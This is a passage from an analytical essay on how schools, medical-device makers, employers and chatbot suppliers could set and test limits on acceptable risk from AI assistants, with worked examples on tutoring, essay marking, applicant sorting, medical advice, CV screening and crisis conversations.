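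Grammar may be part of what an English essay tests, but it has little to do with whether a pupil understands photosynthesis. An assessor therefore needs the mark scheme to decide which differences count as errors. A sensible criterion is then the share of pupils who get the wrong grade, with a separate figure for pupils who write in a second language.

Using the assistant as a second marker is less risky if the teacher marks first and does not see its mark. If the two marks differ by more than five, the school could send the essay to another teacher. But if the assistant marks everyone towards the middle, this rule would flag many of the best and worst essays even when the teacher was right. A teacher who gets false alarms every week may start giving marks closer to the middle to avoid them.

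### What schools are told to require

The UK Department for Education sets the most detailed requirements in *Generative AI* (2026), its product safety standards for schools and colleges in England. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and added standards on cognitive development a year later. It asks suppliers to start by stating the product's intended purpose, learners and educational uses, and to review that statement whenever they add a feature. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed use from which to start a risk assessment, and this statement supplies one, at least nominally.

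The standards for tutoring closely follow the lesson of the Turkish experiment. The product should start with hints and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should also detect when pupils avoid doing the thinking themselves, for example by pasting in an answer, and report this to teachers. Other standards cover time limits that pupils cannot bypass, alerts to the school's safeguarding lead when a pupil seems distressed, a risk assessment for every product, and a formal complaints procedure.

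None of these requirements sets an acceptable level of risk. A supplier has to report how often pupils let the product do their thinking, but there is no rate at which the school should stop using it. Testing must be "sufficient", and products must block harmful content "effectively and reliably". A school could set its own limits, for example that the product gives a full solution before the pupil has made an attempt in no more than 2 per cent of sessions. It would have to define an attempt so that typing "don't know" doesn't count. In a written answer from April, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), the minister Olivia Bailey said that any use of AI by pupils should be assessed by "evaluating the benefits and risks", which also leaves the acceptable level open.

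UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education recommends a minimum age of 13 for using these tools in class. This clearly defines which students may be exposed to the tools, but it does not limit the harm to students who are old enough to use them.

FRA comes closest to stating an acceptable level. Its report treats a risk to a right as acceptable when the system does not interfere with the right, or interferes only as far as is justified. This short form of the Charter test can rule out a use, but the admissions office cannot use it to decide whether 15 wrongful rejections are too many.

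FRA interviewed people who provided or used software that assesses young children's reading. All of them recognised a risk of discrimination and four out of five mentioned privacy or data protection, but nobody mentioned the right to education. Several accepted that the software could misjudge a child. An expert thought the greatest danger was teachers getting wrong information over a long period, and worried that schools would use the data to label children as poor readers.

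Some had nevertheless found problems by looking at particular children. One deployer noticed that the software could underrate children who spoke another language at home, because they did not know some of the words, and asked the provider to change the texts. Others saw that an eye-tracking system could misjudge children with dyslexia or poor sight. The agency also spoke to six parents, only one of whom had known such systems existed. The parents saw benefits, such as more individual support, but some worried about how the systems would handle dialects and stuttering. A provider could measure the error rate separately for each group of children these concerns involve.

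### Three acceptance decisions

The city can now fill in a decision for each use. The limits are invented for this example, and the city set them before it looked at the results.

| | Tutoring in mathematics | Marking essays | Sorting applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the Act's list** | No, while only pupils use the feedback | Yes, if the mark counts | Yes |
| **Harm** | Pupil learns less than without the assistant | Wrong grade, or a need for help that nobody notices | Qualified person loses a place |
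| **Limit** | At most 0.1 standard deviations below pupils without it, on tests without AI; the same for the weakest fifth | At most 2% of essays with the wrong grade, in every language group | At most 1% wrongly rejected after review, in every group |
| **Evidence** | Guardrails largely prevented the loss in one school trial; no local data | In university essays, 37% to 63% in the right class at best; no local data | 0.6% overall, 1.5% for applicants from schools abroad |
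| **Decision** | Accept for a one-term trial with 1,600 pupils, tutoring mode only | Reject for grades; accept for comments on drafts | Reject |
| **Before wider use** | Meet both limits at the end of term | Test on 1,000 local essays that two teachers have marked | Have a specialist read foreign certificates, then repeat the test |
| **Decision lapses if** | Pupils can open the plain mode, teachers use the reports for grades, or the model changes | Teachers start copying comments into final assessments, or the model changes | Not applicable |
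| **Decision-maker** | City's head of schools, after hearing parents and teachers | Each school's head teacher | Director of admissions |

If the city rejects the sorting use, clerks will go back to sorting the applications, and the city may never have measured how often they make mistakes. It should have experienced staff re-examine a sample of the clerks' decisions in the same way. If clerks wrongly reject 3 per cent of qualified applicants from schools abroad, the assistant with human review would halve that rate but still exceed the limit. The city could then reasonably use the assistant for a year while it works on the certificates. It should record this as a temporary exception rather than raise the limit to 1.5 per cent, and it should tell the applicants.

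## Health care, hiring and consumer chat

A city that buys an assistant for its schools can choose how it will be used, test each use and reject those that fail. Nobody does this for a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain or confides in one. An employer could vet uses in the same way, but it may not know that its staff are using an assistant to decide whom to interview.

### How makers of medical devices weigh risk against benefit

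Makers of medical devices have had a full risk-management standard, ISO 14971, since 2000. Top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the plan for each device turns that policy into criteria. The criteria must take account of regulations, technical standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders, as van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the 2019 edition, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*.

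A blunt policy could keep some of a company's products off the market. The Johner Institute gives the example of a rule that no device may carry a risk of death.

The maker may weigh an individual risk against the device's benefit only if the risk is still too high after the usual safeguards and reducing it further is impracticable. Benefit here means better health for patients, better management of their care or better public health, so revenue doesn't count. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the maker must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it.

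Suppose a device advises people with chest pain whether to call an ambulance (the figures are invented).

| Users | Number a year | Reach hospital in time because of the device | Wrongly stay at home because of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 1,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Without diabetes | 9,000 | 37 | 1 |
| All | 10,000 | 40 | 6 |

The device does much more good than harm overall, but it does more harm than good to people with diabetes, whose heart attacks more often have unusual symptoms. The maker can exclude them from the intended use and have the device ask about diabetes before it gives advice. That changes the balance of good against harm from 40 against 6 to 37 against 1.

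The maker then weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the intended use. Before 2019, makers compared the overall risk with a criterion and considered benefits only if the device didn't meet it. Van Vroonhoven says it was unclear which criterion applied and whether benefits could count from the start. The maker must also disclose significant remaining risks, so that a doctor can choose a different device for a particular patient. After launch, the maker must look for new information and reconsider whether the remaining risks are acceptable if the benefit proves smaller than expected or a safer technology appears.

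A device that runs on a general-purpose model can still have an intended use. Sobande (2025), in *GPAI with Systemic Risks*, advises device makers to evaluate the model for that use themselves and to treat its developer as a critical supplier.

### Medical questions to a chatbot that is not sold as a device

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's uploaded health records to explain test results and help them prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That statement matters in the United States because the law there defines a medical device by its intended use.

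Someone with diabetes and chest pain can still ask the chatbot the question that the device maker excluded. Under ISO 14971, a maker has to consider such off-label use if it is reasonably foreseeable. But a company that doesn't regard its product as a device has no duty to follow the standard, so it may have no documented benefit-risk analysis.

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the disclaimer alone should not determine a product's intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can also infer intended use from the product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about its customers. Martin and Peile treat the lack of guardrails against diagnosis as a design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

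OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, which is stronger evidence of intent than the missing guardrails. A company can fail to prevent a use without intending it, and a chatbot that refused everything resembling a diagnosis could hardly explain a blood test. The argument would also be difficult to limit to ChatGPT Health, since people ask ordinary chat assistants the same questions.

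### Where the FDA stands

The FDA doesn't currently treat general chatbots as medical devices. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots fall outside the agency's purview. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support software (Foley, *Digital Health Policy*, 2026). Makary, then the commissioner, said of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added, in the remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables decision support tools*, that the agency would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns.

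US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, one criterion is that the software advises a health care professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A patient using a chatbot alone is not in that position, so this exclusion is a poor justification for exempting consumer products.

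In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it said was neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA proposes to rate risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own. The second is what happens if somebody relies on a wrong output. An assistant that explains what a medicine is for would rate low on the first scale. One that tells a parent how much to give a child would rate higher, and one that orders the medicine would rate higher still. The rating on the second scale would depend on how badly an overdose of that medicine would harm the child.

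Covington points out that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk requires. The FDA also acknowledges that the usual tests may not work, because the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). One alternative it has raised is to assess such software partly as the medical profession assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting.

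The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for better monitoring afterwards. This could work for a hospital device, because the hospital has records of what happened to its patients, but it would work poorly for a consumer chatbot, because a user it wrongly reassures may never tell the company.

Patients, health care providers and device companies filed hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That makes sense for a model's error rate, but a hospital still has to judge whether its own doctors have time to check the output.

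### Evidence of benefit and of error

The potential benefit is large. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors who ask questions and order tests step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

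The emergency cases are the fairer comparison because the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally pass the hardest cases to specialists or a team. A gap of 33 correct diagnoses per 100 patients is still substantial. But the cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

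A system can also be more accurate than doctors but more dangerous. Suppose the system misses 20 diagnoses in 100 and doctors miss 53, but four of the system's mistakes send a dangerously ill patient home and only two of the doctors' mistakes do. A benefit-risk analysis should consider the consequences of each kind of mistake as well as the total number of mistakes.

Martin and Peile cite cases of consumer chatbots giving misleading medical advice "nearly 50 percent of the time". They don't break that figure down by severity, so it could include both harmless oversimplifications and advice to ignore a stroke. It also can't be compared with Microsoft's 83 per cent, because MAI-DxO could get test results on request, whereas a person at home describes their own symptoms and may leave out the important one.

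Martin and Peile add that disadvantaged users are more likely to elicit errors from the system and have a strong financial reason to believe that nothing is wrong. These users may also gain the most from free advice, so an assessor should look at their results separately.

A chatbot's supplier could use the device makers' method without waiting for the FDA. It could list the medical questions it expects, set a limit on how often the chatbot wrongly reassures people with urgent symptoms, and have clinicians check a sample of real answers against that limit for each group of users.

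### An employee who screens CVs with a forbidden tool

Suppose a recruiter has 300 applications for one job and an afternoon to read them. The company pays for an AI office assistant whose terms forbid using it to screen job applicants. The recruiter pastes in the CVs anyway, gets a shortlist of 33 and rejects everyone else.

Nobody has judged the risk to the 267 people left out. The supplier had forbidden the use and so did not assess it, the employer did not know about it, and the recruiter saw only a plausible list.

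Bertuzzi finds no clear answer to whether misuse by a single employee is enough to give a company the provider's duties under Article 25. Barry Scannell, a lawyer, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could become a high-risk provider without realising it. The company might find out only when a rejected applicant uses data protection law to ask how it made the decision. The maximum fine is the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

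The recruiter was doing the company's work, and a rule that excused ignorance would reward employers for not looking, although it seems harsh to punish a company for failing to assess something it had never heard of. The misuse is also easy to foresee. Another lawyer, Victoria Hordern, told Bertuzzi that companies know employees may use AI tools in ways the company has not permitted, and that some try to prevent this through policies and training. A policy will do little if the recruiter still has to review 300 CVs in one afternoon.

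The supplier has a reasonable legal defence. Dessislava Savova, also a lawyer, distinguishes between designing a system for a high-risk use and merely not preventing that use, and this supplier has gone further by prohibiting it. (Bertuzzi wonders what would happen if a supplier banned CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. Under the Commission's later draft guidelines, which require consistent exclusion, that supplier would be in a weaker position.)

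The defence is less convincing as a matter of safety, because a banned use still belongs in the supplier's register. The supplier is also better placed to detect unfair treatment. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the assistant shortlists 24 of the men and 9 of the women. That is 12 per cent of the men and 9 per cent of the women, so a woman's chance of being shortlisted is a quarter lower than a man's.

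Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission could require further investigation when a job evaluation system shows a consistent 20 per cent disparity in scores between protected groups. If the same threshold applied to shortlisting rates, this gap would exceed it, but one vacancy can't show that the gap is consistent. Even if the assistant treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large, favouring either sex, more than half the time. Chance could not plausibly explain the same gap across 1,000 similar vacancies. No single employer has that many vacancies, and the supplier won't look for a gap if it acts as though nobody uses the assistant for hiring. The supplier could also test the assistant without customer data, by submitting identical CVs under different names.

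The employer should therefore have decided whether to screen applicants this way, since it makes the hiring decision and owes applicants an explanation. The supplier should have assessed the risk that people would ignore its ban, and given employers a way to block or detect such requests. The recruiter should not have decided alone, because they could not see the assistant's record or what happened to the applicants the assistant left out. Once the employer finds out, it should have someone read the 267 rejected applications before it fills the job.

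### Crisis conversations in consumer chat

MedTech Dive reported that William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee about a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they used them for mental health.

A much smaller share are in immediate danger, but the number of people is large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, gives an initial estimate that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users cited in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, that comes to

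800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people return every week, to 62 million, if the people are different each week.

OpenAI also measured how well ChatGPT responded after an update to GPT-5, the model it then used by default.

| Where OpenAI measured | Result for conversations about self-harm and suicide |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, with automated scoring | 91% of responses met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
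| 630 responses to difficult conversations, with experts as judges | 52% fewer undesired responses than from the older GPT-4o |
| Real conversations | An estimated 65% fewer responses that fell short of the standard |

OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The remaining 9 per cent therefore can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of them a week. The 65 per cent reduction does come from real traffic, but OpenAI doesn't give the rate before the update. If 10 per cent of responses fell short then, 3.5 per cent still do, but the current figure would be 0.35 per cent if the earlier rate was 1 per cent.

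The number of people at risk is uncertain too, because software that screens for something rare also flags people who are not in danger. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users are planning suicide, and the software detects 80 per cent of them, or 640,000. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else, or about 560,000 people. The total is again 1.2 million, but nearly half of those flagged are not planning suicide, and the software has missed 160,000 people who are.

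### Why these figures do not measure harm

Even perfect detection would show only how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, and many of them were probably in crisis before they opened it. Some may have called a helpline because of its response and others may have gotten worse, but the published figures don't cover what happened after the conversation. Whether a response meets OpenAI's standard also doesn't establish whether it helped or harmed the person.

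To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people and what would have happened without the chatbot. They could get closer to an estimate by introducing a new safeguard in randomly chosen regions a few weeks before the rest and comparing hospital admissions for self-harm. Holding back a safeguard that already works would be hard to defend, but companies often release updates in stages anyway.

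Lawsuits can provide details of individual cases that percentages don't capture. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A court can examine the whole conversation and the person's circumstances to decide whether the company is liable. But an allegation does not establish that the chatbot caused the death, and even a judgment for the family would not show how often such deaths occur. A supplier should still reopen its risk assessment when it receives a credible complaint, rather than wait for a verdict.

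Until someone measures outcomes, a limit has to be based on the quality of responses. OpenAI's experts agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a response was desirable, so whether a system met a rule that 99 per cent of responses must be "appropriate" would depend heavily on who rated them. A supplier could set a strict limit for failures that clinicians can recognise more easily, such as encouraging self-harm or discouraging someone from seeking help, and a looser one for tone. Both limits should apply separately to teenagers and to long conversations.

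OpenAI planned to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and methods change. It could show whether responses are improving by scoring each new model with both the old and new methods.

### Who can see the harm and who can prevent it

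| Setting | Who can see the harm | Who can prevent it | Criterion that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions to a chatbot | A doctor, if the patient seeks care and mentions the chatbot | The supplier; a doctor only if the patient asks in time | Benefit against risk for each group of patients, with a limit on false reassurance about urgent symptoms |
| CV screening against the terms | Hardly anyone in a single vacancy; the supplier or a regulator across many | The employer, through its hiring process; the supplier, by blocking requests | A limit on unequal treatment, with reasons and a fresh review for rejected applicants |
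| Crisis conversations | Families, doctors and coroners, one case at a time | The supplier during the conversation; people close to the user if they find out | A minimum standard for responses now; a cap on total harm and a limit for each person once somebody can measure outcomes |

Benefits weigh differently against risk in each setting. A patient who accepts a small risk from medical advice may also benefit from that advice, but a rejected applicant gains nothing from the time a recruiter saves. In consumer chat, comforting millions of lonely people is a real benefit, but it is a poor reason to tolerate a preventable failure with someone in crisis. A tiny failure rate can also affect many people, as with the assistant that had a billion users.

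The supplier can act in all three settings but is seldom the first to learn of the harm. In education, the city could check its own rejected applications, but here the supplier depends on hospitals, employers and families to report it, and they may not know that a chatbot was involved. Hospitals could start by asking patients on admission whether they had followed a chatbot's advice.
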